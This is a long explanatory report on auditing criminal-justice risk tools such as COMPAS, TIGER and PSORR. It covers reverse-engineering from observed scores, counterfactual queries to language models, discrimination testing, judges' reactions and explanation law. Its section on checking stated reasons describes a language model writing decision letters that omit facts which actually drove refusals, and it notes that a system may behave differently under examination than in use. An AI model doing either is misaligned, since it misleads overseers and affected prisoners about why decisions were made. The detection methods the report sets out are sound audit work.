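ProPublica collected the COMPAS scores and criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), it reported that Black defendants were 77% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score for violent risk, after controlling for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company equivant "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that the scores were racially biased.

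In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to recover part of the formula from the same data. The developer's guide for practitioners gives the violent score as a weighted sum. Being older now and at first arrest lowers it, while a history of violence, a history of noncompliance, and problems with work or education raise it. Rudin and colleagues had most of the items on violence but none of the twelve on work and education. An ordinary regression would have been unreliable because it attributes the effect of the missing answers to age if those answers are related to age.

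Their way around this was to look only at the lowest scores. The parole rule shows how it works. Suppose an outsider knows the score and sentence length of many prisoners but not their severity or reports. At each sentence length, the lowest possible score belongs to a prisoner with a severity of 1 and no reports:

$$0.4 + 0.1\,\min(L, 10)$$

The outsider can see the cap without making any queries by plotting scores against sentence length. The lower edge of the points rises to 1.4 at ten years and then stays flat.

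But this method works only if the data include a prisoner with the lowest possible score at every sentence length. If courts never gave more than ten years for a severity below 5, the lower edge would jump from 1.4 to 3.0 just past ten years. The outsider would then conclude that a long sentence counts heavily, even though the additional years don't count at all.

For COMPAS, the corresponding person has a clean record and was first arrested at their current age. Rudin and colleagues assumed that their data contained such people at most ages, with the lowest possible answers on everything else. They could check this for the criminal record but not for the questions about work or drug use. If the guide's formula were right, the lower edge would be a straight line. It was clearly curved. They approximated it for the violent score by four straight pieces:

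| Age | Change in raw violent score per year |
|---|---|
| up to 21.8 | −0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.5 | −0.070 |
| 34.5 to 47.9 | −0.040 |
| above 47.9 | −0.026 |

A year of age therefore makes about eight times as much difference at 20 as at 50. The fit used only 92 people, but the edge was smooth and had few outliers, so the evidence against a straight line is good.

The slopes are less certain, and they aren't quite partial derivatives. Everyone on the edge was first arrested at their current age, so moving along it changes both age variables at once. In the guide's formula, the slope would be the sum of the two variables' coefficients. Two queries that differed only in current age would separate the two coefficients.

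Rudin and colleagues also looked for interactions. They subtracted the age curve from the general score and asked several machine-learning methods to predict what was left, with and without age. The typical error of the boosted trees was 0.507 with age and 0.513 without it. They took the small difference as a sign that age adds to the score separately and doesn't combine with criminal history.

### What the scores suggested about criminal history and race

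After removing the age curve from the COMPAS scores, Rudin and colleagues expected the remainder to depend on criminal history. They found no clear relation between the general score and the number of earlier charges, and only a slight one between the violent score and past violence. They concluded that both scores depend only weakly on criminal history, which is odd for a tool that predicts crime. One possible reason is that COMPAS relies more on survey questions, such as how hard it is for the defendant to find a job that pays above the minimum wage.

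Somebody may also have entered the wrong data. One defendant had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but had the lowest possible violent score. According to the guide, only the two age variables can lower a score, so Rudin and colleagues suspect wrong or missing inputs in cases like this. They couldn't confirm it because they saw the public criminal records but not the completed questionnaires.

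*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account. The paper reproduced ProPublica's regression and also found a large coefficient for race, but it objected to the treatment of age. ProPublica had divided defendants into three broad age groups, which poorly capture the steep effect of age, especially among the young. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so the race coefficient could include part of the effect of age. An earlier version of the paper (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) had wrongly said that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, and the published version corrected this to the three groups.

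They then predicted the remainders with and without race:

| Typical error of boosted trees | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| General score | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Violent score | 0.452 | 0.443 |

Rudin and colleagues regard these differences as small. A rough calculation makes the difference for the general score look less negligible. If it came from a constant gap between two racial groups of equal size, and race were unrelated to the other inputs, the gap would be about 0.25 raw points. Being four years younger changes the reconstructed general score of someone under 33 by the same amount. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the formula contains race, because the missing survey answers could produce it.

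For every accurate model of COMPAS that used race, they found one nearly as accurate that didn't. They rightly concluded that an accurate model that uses race can't prove that COMPAS does, but an accurate model without race can't prove that COMPAS ignores it either. Rudin had already worked with Fisher and Dominici on a more cautious approach, which considers all the models that imitate COMPAS well and finds those that depend on race the most and the least.

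### The developer's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied on the company's behalf. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues quote the pair's main objections and respond to them.

Jackson and Mendoza said that the formula in the practitioners' guide was an informal description and that discussing transformed variables was beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues responded that it was an equation. Jackson and Mendoza's reply seems to concede the central finding, since there would be no transformations to discuss if age entered the formula as a plain number of years.

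Another objection was that the tests for a remaining effect of age always included age at first arrest, which is related to current age. This criticism is fair, because a model could recover much of the information about current age from age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none.

The most damaging correction concerned criminal history, which the researchers had measured by charges, although COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the general score showed a somewhat clearer lower edge, and they then thought cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. The weak dependence they originally found may therefore be partly due to using the wrong input.

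The two sides also disagreed about how many variables the model uses. Rudin and colleagues had written that COMPAS uses up to 137. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different paper, equivant had already said that most of the 137 items identify a person's needs and don't predict risk. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 of them.

### Why free queries would have been better evidence

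An analyst who could query the model freely could have settled the main dispute in minutes by entering one defendant's answers, changing the age from 20 to 30 and then from 50 to 60, and comparing the changes in the score. Unmeasured answers couldn't distort the comparison, because they would be the same each time. It also wouldn't matter whether any real defendant had given that combination of answers.

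Observed scores offer none of these advantages. People who differ in age also differ in employment, drug use and other factors, some of them unrecorded. The analyst sees only the combinations that occur in the data, and has to trust that the recorded facts match what was entered into the program. To compensate, Rudin and colleagues had to assume that every input adds to the score separately, that no input except the age variables can lower it, and that the lowest-scoring people are present in the data. They acknowledge that outsiders can't verify these assumptions.

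Glenn Rodríguez discovered a mistake in his COMPAS form only after the parole board had turned him down. According to Rudin and colleagues, he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. Querying COMPAS once with the corrected answer would have shown whether it had.

*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examines how accurately and reliably the tool predicts at a jail in New Mexico. Validation studies like this one don't show which factors a score relies on, because two formulas that use different factors can predict equally well.

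### Changing one fact in a written case

A *language model* is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written questions. An analyst can write out a case, ask the model to decide it, record the answer, then change one fact and ask again. This is a counterfactual query written in prose instead of entered on a form. Its advantage over the COMPAS data is that the rest of the text stays the same.

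Changing one detail of a case can alter its meaning in other ways, even when the other words stay the same. If the analyst changes a prisoner's age from 30 to 80 and leaves in a sentence about his young children, the altered case is strange, which may itself affect the model's output. Replacing a name changes several things at once, since a name may suggest race, sex, social class and decade of birth.

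The best-known early application is now history. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write 96 case templates and kept 70, on subjects from loans and visas to organ transplants and parole. In each case, "yes" is the answer the person would want. They filled every template with nine ages, three genders and five racial categories, giving

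$$70 \times 9 \times 3 \times 5 = 9{,}450$$

questions. Human raters gave the templates an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality.

Tamkin and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, rather than counting its answers. They converted this probability to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". A group's *discrimination score* is the average difference in log odds between that group and a baseline, a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.9 only to 0.96, so the same score can change more decisions in close cases than in easy ones.

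Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over the baseline, but was less favourable to people over 60. When Tamkin and colleagues suggested race and gender through names instead of explicit labels, the effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller. The racial effects were still in the same direction, but the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to consider how to avoid discrimination before deciding, reduced the differences considerably.

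The statistical summary made assumptions that could have been checked against the raw answers. It fitted a single straight line to ages from 20 to 100, the form that proved wrong for COMPAS. It also gave race, gender and age separate effects, so a penalty that applied only to elderly Black women would appear only as small changes in the three average effects. The experiment included every combination, so anyone with the raw answers could look for such a penalty directly, whereas a set of observed scores might not include the people needed for the comparison.

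The larger limitation is that all the cases were invented. Tamkin and colleagues call studies of real applications the gold standard, and they don't endorse using language models for such high-stakes decisions. Real case files are longer and messier than a paragraph, and a caseworker may overrule the model. Claude 2.0 is also several generations old, so the biases of a model in use in 2026 may differ in direction or size. The templates are public, however, and easy to rerun on a newer model.

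### How many repeats does a small effect need?

Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same case can lead to refusal in one run and release in the next. An analyst who runs two versions of a case once each learns almost nothing from getting different answers, because the difference may be due to chance.

Datta and colleagues give a bound, for their own random sampling, that also works here. To estimate a rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to take

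$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent runs. Estimating a refusal rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 runs.

Comparing two versions takes more, because both rates are uncertain. If the model refuses about half the time, and d is the true difference between the two rates, the analyst needs roughly 4/d² runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level:

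| True difference in refusal rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 100 |
| 10 | 400 |
| 5 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 40,000 |

Testing more facts increases the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who tests twenty facts that make no difference, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Reading the probability of "yes" directly, as Tamkin and colleagues did, takes one run, whereas thousands of runs would only estimate it. Not every provider discloses such probabilities, and the method suits only a model that answers at once. If the model reasons in writing first, each run may produce different reasoning and therefore a different probability.

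Wording is a separate source of noise, and repeating the same text cannot remove it. A fact might strongly affect a model's decision in one phrasing of the case and have no effect in another. Tamkin and colleagues had their templates rewritten in the first person, as formal bullet points, as lists of pros and cons, and in emotional language, and the pattern of discrimination remained.

The efficient design uses each wording twice, with and without the changed fact, and averages the differences. Differences in harshness between wordings then cancel out, provided they affect both versions equally, and only the variation in the effect itself remains. If the effect has a standard deviation of σ across wordings, detecting an average effect of d takes about 8σ²/d² wordings. If σ is 0.5 in log odds, 70 wordings would be enough to detect an average effect of about 0.17, which would move a probability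 from 0.5 to 0.54. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take 800 wordings.

If twenty runs of a sentencing case with the defendant's race changed show no difference, race may still have a large effect. Twenty runs would usually miss a gap of ten percentage points, which would be very large in a court.

### Checking stated reasons

A language model can also write a letter explaining its decision, but the letter is more output from the same model and may not describe what affected the decision. Single-fact queries, which change one fact and leave the rest alone, provide an independent check. If changing a fact changes the decision and the letter doesn't mention that fact, the stated reasons are incomplete.

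Researchers compared stated accounts of how decisions are made with the actual decisions before language models existed. The COMPAS guide described a formula, but the lower edge of the scores contradicted its description of how age was used. Von Helversen and Rieskamp made a similar comparison in their study of prosecutors.

Randomness makes the check slightly harder to apply to a language model, because a fact may decide some runs and not others. Suppose a model reads prisoner A's file, which mentions that A's brother has a criminal conviction, and refuses parole in 750 of 1,000 runs. When the analyst deletes the sentence about the brother, the model refuses in 600 of 1,000. However one pairs the runs of the two versions, at least 150 of the 750 refusals are paired with a run that doesn't refuse parole. If only 20 of the 750 refusal letters mention the brother, then at least 130 letters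 omit him even though his conviction made the difference, leaving aside sampling error.

Nobody can say which 130 they are. For a single letter, the analyst can say at most that the brother's conviction raised the chance of refusal from 60% to 75%. This would still be a strong reason to reconsider the case.

The reverse test is weaker, because a letter may be accurate even if deleting a fact it cites changes nothing. For the prisoner in the earlier example who scored 7.3, a letter that cited the six reports would correctly account for 2.7 of those points, although the board would refuse parole without them too. Before calling a cited reason false, the analyst should delete it together with other cited reasons, or check the probability of refusal instead of the decision. If the probability stays the same in every combination, the model probably didn't use the fact.

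When a model writes its reasons before deciding, it produces the decision from text that includes those reasons. An analyst who changes a fact in the file therefore measures its total effect, including any effect it has through the reasoning. To measure the direct effect, the analyst can keep the reasoning from the first run, paste it under the altered file and ask only for the decision. If the decision still changes, the fact is affecting it other than through the written reasoning.

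## Can courts, defendants and regulators use such explanations?

Suppose prisoner A's lawyer shows a judge that the board's model would have released A if A's sentence had been five years. The judge may answer that the sentence is actually twelve years. Eight American judges reacted similarly when researchers showed them counterfactual explanations of a risk score. Their reaction matters because many proposals for explaining decision models assume that officials will know what to do with an explanation.

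### How eight judges read counterfactuals

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eight sitting state court judges. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool for decisions about releasing defendants before trial. The tool uses the defendant's age, the pending charge and seven measures of criminal history. It computes two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing a court date, and adds a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own table to convert these into a recommendation, which the judge can reject.

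The judges considered invented defendants based on real cases from a county in Iowa. For each one, the judge read the facts and the recommendation, thought aloud and made a decision. The researchers then showed the judge single changes to the record that would have altered the recommendation, with those that made it more lenient in one box and those that made it harsher in another. They then asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision.

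All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. One saw a version in which the defendant had missed one hearing instead of two, and asked whether the defendant had now missed only one. Another was stuck because the two boxes conflicted and the form didn't indicate which was true. When a hypothetical record included a pending charge, one judge asked what the charge was, although the model treats all pending charges alike. Yacoby and colleagues warn that such a mistake could be serious in court. A judge who detained someone over a conviction that existed only in an explanation would probably violate that person's right to due process.

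After the researchers cleared up the misunderstanding, the judges generally ignored the counterfactuals. One judge asked the question that became the paper's title. The researchers had meant the counterfactuals to inform judges about the tool, since a judge might rely on it less after learning that a minor change in the record changes the recommendation a lot. Only one judge could imagine using them this way. If the recommendation jumped several steps, this judge would question the underlying mathematics, but might also think the original recommendation had been too lenient.

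The same judge saw a second use in live hearings. The judge might discount an old missed court date that was tipping the recommendation if the lawyers could show that the defendant had since been through treatment and turned their life around.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training explains the judges' reaction. Judges often ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, for instance whether a victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had taken more care. A counterfactual that changes the defendant's criminal record doesn't change what anyone did in the case before the court. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study had no comparison group without legal training. The reaction may also have been sensible, because the researchers asked whether the judges would change a decision about a defendant, and the counterfactuals contained no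 new facts about that defendant. The judges might have found the counterfactuals more relevant if they had been asked how far to trust the tool.

All eight judges misread the display, but the researchers recruited them through direct requests and personal referrals in two states, and tested only one design. If the judges had been a random sample, the result would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 69% of such judges would misread this display. After the first four interviews, the researchers gave the other four judges an interactive lesson on what counterfactuals mean and how to use them. Nearly all could then explain counterfactuals correctly, but the lesson didn't change how they made their decisions, so poor instructions are a less likely cause of the misreading.

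The study is good evidence that an accurate counterfactual can confuse an experienced judge, but weaker evidence that counterfactuals never change decisions. The judges completed an average of 4.4 cases each, or about 35 in total. Even if these cases were independent, seeing no changed decisions in 35 cases would be compatible with counterfactuals changing up to 8% of decisions. The study also didn't include defendants, who have more reason than a judge to care which fact tipped the recommendation.

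### What the law requires

American law entitles a criminal defendant to less explanation than a loan applicant. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a six-year prison sentence imposed after a report that included COMPAS scores. Eric Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the developer of COMPAS kept its method secret. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his own answers and the public records that went into the scores. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, that the judge must have independent reasons for the sentence, and that the report must warn that the developer does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

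Checking the inputs can reveal an error but not whether it affected the result, as Glenn Rodríguez found with his COMPAS form. A couldn't tell from the form alone that correcting the sentence from 12 years to 11 would leave the decision unchanged, while correcting the severity from 6 to 5 would lead to release.

Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused loan applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, either up front or on request. The official commentary advises against listing more than four reasons. It also allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying how that factor counted against the applicant, so the lender doesn't have to give a counterfactual.

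The commentary allows lenders that use scores to select the reasons in several ways. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and name the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it. If the score is a sum of separate terms, this amounts to ranking Shapley values with the population as the baseline, so it has the same weakness. With the evenly spread population as the baseline, a letter to A would list the offence and the sentence but not the reports, although two fewer reports would have led to release.

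European law comes closer to requiring counterfactuals. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that providing a complex formula would not be enough.

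As an example, the court said that the national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This wording permits counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them, and the court didn't specify which variations the company must report. A derivative alone wouldn't fit the example. For A, a suitable statement would be that a severity of 5, or a sentence of less than six years, would have led to release.

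A company that claims the information is protected as a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. But the regulation doesn't cover authorities that carry out criminal penalties, so a prisoner can't simply rely on this ruling against a prison service.

The EU's AI Act may go further. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include many that assess creditworthiness and some that assess the risk of reoffending. The organisation that used the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals, and "main elements"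 could mean a list of factors.

Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same category of systems, so it is uncertain whether it applies before the later date.

### Who can probe the tools that prisons use?

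A right to an explanation is of little use if nobody outside the agency can check the explanation. Outsiders are far from being able to run queries on tools such as those in Michigan, Louisiana and Poland.

The Michigan Department of Corrections planned to test a new system for assigning security levels at selected men's prisons, starting on 1 December 2026. A prisoner's level affects movement, supervision and access to activities such as vocational training and higher education. The department's announcement, reproduced in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026), says the tool should predict future violence about 30% more accurately. Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation that works with agencies in 19 states, helped to develop it.

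*Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) lists what the announcement leaves out: the information the tool will use, the basis for the claimed 30% improvement, whether staff can override a classification, and any safeguards against bias. The 30% figure is hard to interpret without a definition. If the present system classifies 70 of every 100 prisoners correctly, a 30% improvement could mean 30% more correct classifications, which would raise the number to 91, or 30% fewer errors, which would raise it to 79.

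Even the type of technology is unclear. FOX 2 Detroit's *A.I. being used in Michigan prisons to reduce inmate violence* describes the system as artificial intelligence, but Cartwright notes that the department's announcement does not. The missing list of inputs matters more to a prisoner than the label, because nobody can choose a factor to vary without knowing which factors the tool uses.

The score has more power in Louisiana, where the tool is called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). The corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it about a decade ago to identify prisoners who needed classes or counselling. ProPublica reported that officials began using it in parole decisions in 2018 and that it became the only measure of eligibility in 2024. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings,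 although not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole.

ProPublica identified some of the tool's inputs, including work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. None of the inputs reflects what a prisoner has done in prison to improve. Calvin Alexander, the nearly blind prisoner in ProPublica's report, had completed anger management classes and learned a trade. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible. No counterfactual could have given him useful advice about his conduct in prison, because the tool doesn't count it, but one could have helped if one of his past revocations had been recorded wrongly.

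Alexander's case also shows how an explanation of the model can miss the reason for a decision. Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER rating and a similar criminal history, and the board paroled him in 2021 after his prison's warden praised his work on his addictions. The two men's scores don't explain the different outcomes. The law had changed between the two cases, and a rating that the board could overrule in Allen's case prevented Alexander from getting a hearing.

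The department declined ProPublica's interview requests and didn't answer questions about the tool. The law's author, State Senator Patrick McMath, had told a Senate committee that he wanted to make the parole system more efficient. The chair of the parole board, Sheryl Ranatza, said in a statement that the governor's reforms would enhance public safety. Neither statement explains how the tool turns a prisoner's record into a rating.

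Poland's prison service has spent more than a year introducing PSORR, a system for assessing the risk of reoffending. Deputy justice minister Maria Ejchart presented it in February 2025 as a leap into the future. The system covers everyone with a sentence of at least three months, and its results inform decisions about work outside prison, temporary leave and early release. A prison educator, a psychologist and a security officer each answer its questions independently, and it produces a risk estimate between 20% and 100%.

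According to the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights asked the justice ministry in December 2025 for the source code, a full list of factors, their weights, and the rates of false positives and false negatives. The ministry didn't provide them, and at the end of July 2026 the foundation filed a complaint about the ministry's inaction. When the newspaper published its report, the court had not set a hearing date and the ministry had not answered the newspaper's questions.

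Unlike Alexander, Polish judges can see the data that staff entered, because a PSORR report includes it in a descriptive part. The result does not bind the court. Tomasz Huminiak, who heads the penitentiary division of a court in Opole, told Rzeczpospolita that the descriptive part is often more valuable than the percentages. Sometimes the system gives a negative forecast when the prison governor supports release, and the judge then has to check the data entered.

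Huminiak also criticises the system for ignoring that a factor's importance depends on the offence. He considers job prospects crucial when someone is in prison for not paying maintenance, but secondary when the offence was insulting an officer. In sensitivity analysis terms, he is saying that the model lacks an interaction between the factor and the offence. Someone who could run PSORR could test this with four queries, by changing the job prospects once for each offence and comparing the two effects. Without that access, the judge can only adjust the weights mentally.

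A defence lawyer, Monika Gorząch, objects to the 20% minimum because she is certain that some of her clients will not reoffend. Paweł Kobes, an expert on prison law at the University of Warsaw, replies that the risk is never zero. It is unclear from the published range whether the program raises every lower result to 20% or simply starts its scale there. If it raises lower results, further progress by a prisoner at the minimum would not change the score. If the scale starts at 20%, progress may still show at every level above it.

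### What does an auditor need besides answers?

An auditor who can query a model freely is much better placed than anyone outside these three prison systems. Even so, some questions about A's refusal need other material:

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Would a severity of 5 have led to release? | queries to the version that scored A |
| Did staff enter A's record correctly? | the stored inputs and the original documents |
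| Did the board follow the score? | the logged score and the final decision |
| Did the same error affect other prisoners? | logs of all the decisions |
| Is postcode standing in for race? | outcomes, postcodes and race for many prisoners |

*Logged decisions* show how the model was used in each case. A log should contain the inputs at the time, the score, the threshold, the model version and any change a person made to the result. Recording the inputs is especially important for a system like Michigan's, which will use continually updated data, because a prisoner's record may have changed by the time anyone examines a decision. Logs also let an auditor rerun old cases. If 300 randomly chosen cases all reproduce their logged scores, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the logged cases would fail to match.

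The *deployed version* matters because a small update can change an explanation. Suppose the board later raised the cap on sentence length from 10 years to 15. A's score would then be 4.5, and the derivative for sentence length would be 0.1. An auditor who tested only the new version would report that each year adds to A's score, although the last two years of A's sentence made no difference when the board refused parole. The decision on A would still change at a sentence of six years, so checking that threshold alone wouldn't reveal the update. A system may also behave differently under examination than in use, which is another reason to compare its answers with logged decisions.

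An auditor with access to a model's gradients can compute the effects of thousands of inputs in one pass and notice a factor that nobody thought to test. Gradients don't help with models made of decision trees, so for those the auditor needs the trees themselves. Reading the code can also reveal a clause that applies to very few prisoners, which random queries could easily miss.

*Training data* shows what the model learned from and where it has to extrapolate. An auditor can use it to check whether a counterfactual record resembles any real prisoner, and whether the developers trained the model on violence itself or on staff reports of violence. The difference could matter if officers report some groups more readily than others. Queries would show how the model treats a prisoner's record, but not whether the outcomes it learned from were accurate.

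Agencies have some good reasons not to publish all this. The data contains private facts about prisoners and victims, and a vendor may lose business if a competitor obtains its model. These reasons justify restricting access, but a court-appointed expert or a regulator can still examine the material in confidence. The EU court already treats trade secrets this way. Prisoners benefit from an independent check even if they never see the data themselves.

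### Are counterfactuals enough to contest a decision?

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals can help people understand a decision, contest it and change their future behaviour without anyone having to inspect the model's internals. Their case is strongest in disputes about an error in the record, such as a wrong severity for A. One query then shows whether the error led to the refusal, and a judge would easily see its relevance because the altered record is the correct one.

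That may also be the best way to present counterfactuals to judges like those in the study. "The file lists a conviction that belongs to someone else, and without it the model recommends release" describes the actual defendant, whereas "The model would have recommended release if the defendant had one fewer conviction" describes a hypothetical person. Yacoby and colleagues didn't test this kind of wording, but it would fit their explanation of how judges reason.

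Counterfactuals are less useful when the objection is to the rule itself. The legal scholar Sonja Starr told ProPublica that Louisiana's law may violate the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment retroactively, because parole eligibility has traditionally been part of a sentence. That argument depends on when the state introduced the requirement and on the fact that good conduct can't lower the score. It would be no stronger if Alexander knew the smallest change to his record that would make him eligible.

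Barocas and colleagues object that counterfactuals shift power to the decision-maker, who chooses which of many true explanations to disclose. One response is to let the other side choose the queries, as Huang and Grote propose for people who contest decisions. Yacoby and colleagues make a similar suggestion for judges, who might find counterfactuals more helpful if they could ask about a specific change instead of reading a long list. A judge who heard why a defendant had missed a hearing could then ask what the recommendation would be without the missed hearing. This would remove much of the provider's control over the explanation, but the provider would still choose which version of the model they query.

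Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen argue more broadly in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023) that explanations produced after the fact often can't guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements of blame. They call the algorithms that generate such explanations "insincere-by-design" because the algorithms give a plausible account of a decision that another process made.

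This criticism applies most strongly to local surrogate models. A surrogate's slope of 0.022 per year for A's sentence comes from a line that the analyst fitted and the board's model never used. The criticism is weaker against counterfactual queries, because their answers come from the board's model. "With a severity of 5, the score is 3.75" is true of that model however it works internally. But Babic and Cohen are right that such a statement may not give the reason for the refusal, and an official who presents it as the reason claims more than the evidence supports.

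### The case for a readable model

Agencies could avoid the limits of these explanations by not using black boxes for these decisions, as Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasons that a separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right for 90% of cases is wrong for the other 10%, and the person reading it may not know whether it is wrong for their case.

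Rudin's example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest within two years, built from the Florida data that ProPublica collected. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check the result without a computer and see that the list treats young men and young women differently, which would be a good reason to challenge it.

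The main dispute is whether readable models are less accurate. Babic and Cohen also prefer readable models where they are suitable, but accept that this may mean giving up some accuracy in medicine and elsewhere. Rudin considers this trade-off largely a myth when the data consist of meaningful factors, such as ages and convictions. Parole records are data of this kind, so an agency that says it needs a more complicated model should have to prove it. It is less clear whether the trade-off exists for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

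Additive models offer a middle course. An additive model gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results, so the whole model can be shown as a set of graphs. In 2026, researchers who fitted one to 6,172 cases from the COMPAS data reported an AUC of 0.71. This means that the model would rank a randomly chosen person who reoffended above a randomly chosen person who didn't about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is modest accuracy for a decision about someone's freedom, and being able to read the curves doesn't improve it. The cases also all come from one county, and an arrest record isn't a complete record of who committed a crime.

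A purely additive model also can't represent interactions. The additive rule closest to the parole rule, over the evenly spread population, is

$$r^{+} = 0.65\,S + 0.1\,\min(L, 10) + 0.275\,M - 1.375$$

The additive version of the parole rule reproduces 96.2% of the variance in scores, and a prisoner could see which rule applied. But a prisoner with a severity of 3, a ten-year sentence and ten reports scores 3.7 under the original rule and 4.3 under the additive version, which would therefore refuse parole where the original would grant it. Developers can add a few pairs of factors to such a model, but this leaves more graphs to read.

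Readability also doesn't help if the agency keeps the model secret. Even when a simple tool is published, officials may not understand it. The Public Safety Assessment has only nine factors, and its developer publishes their weights. Yet one of the judges whom Yacoby and colleagues interviewed couldn't see why a defendant aged 20 or under, with no criminal history, scored 2 rather than 1 for the risk of a new arrest. The likely reason was the defendant's age, which the judge could have confirmed from the published weights. The judge would still have had to decide whether youth should count against a first-time defendant.
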